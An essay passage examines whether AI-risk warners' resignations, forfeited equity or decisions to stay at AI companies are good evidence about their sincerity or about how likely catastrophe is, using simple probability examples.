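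Such displays are a good guide to whether a mushroom is safe, because someone who eats it has probably done so before and will soon be ill if he is wrong. They are much less reliable for beliefs that experience hasn't had a chance to correct. A neighbour who saw Camping's followers spend their savings might have become more confident in the date he predicted, which was wrong.

Some people who warn about AI have made or risked large sacrifices. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose his shares as a result, which he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after the threat became public, and he kept them. In September 2026, NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned before his equity vested and warned that AI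 could kill all humans.

Someone who expects the world to end gives up less by forfeiting shares, but this does little to explain a resignation unless he is nearly certain. A researcher who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe before she can spend the money still gives up 80% of its expected value. Resignations like these are therefore better evidence that people object to the work, or want to speak freely about it, than that they assign any particular probability to catastrophe.

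Personal sacrifices are weak evidence that the warnings are accurate. Kokotajlo was willing to lose his shares, but his group still published a simulation with a coding mistake. Journalists are more likely to report a resignation over fears of human extinction than one by somebody who found those fears overblown, so readers can't tell from the reported cases how many insiders agree. Former employees may also gain an audience, though Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he put his shares at risk.

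### Staying to build it

Many people who say the risk from AI is high, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, keep working at AI companies. Critics sometimes say that nobody who really believed the chance of extinction was 10% would stay.

People who stay usually answer that AI will be built whether or not they leave, and that they can make it safer from inside. This can be consistent with believing the risk is high. Suppose a researcher thinks her safety work lowers the risk of disaster from 20% to 19.9%. That is far more than most people achieve in a career. But if her work also helps the company move faster and that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, she should leave. She has to estimate both effects herself, and her salary gives her a reason to overestimate how much her work reduces the risk.

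Executives argue more broadly that if other companies will build dangerous AI anyway, it is better for a careful company to be at the front. Every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they may all go faster than any of them considers safe. An executive who only wanted to make money could give the same explanation, so it is weak evidence that he is sincere.

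Staying is still only weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 60% of sincerely worried employees stay, along with 95% of the rest. Staying then multiplies the odds of sincere worry by 0.63, while leaving multiplies them by 8. Outsiders could learn more by asking employees who stay what would make them resign. An employee who names a specific event in advance has made something like a bet, with her job as the stake.
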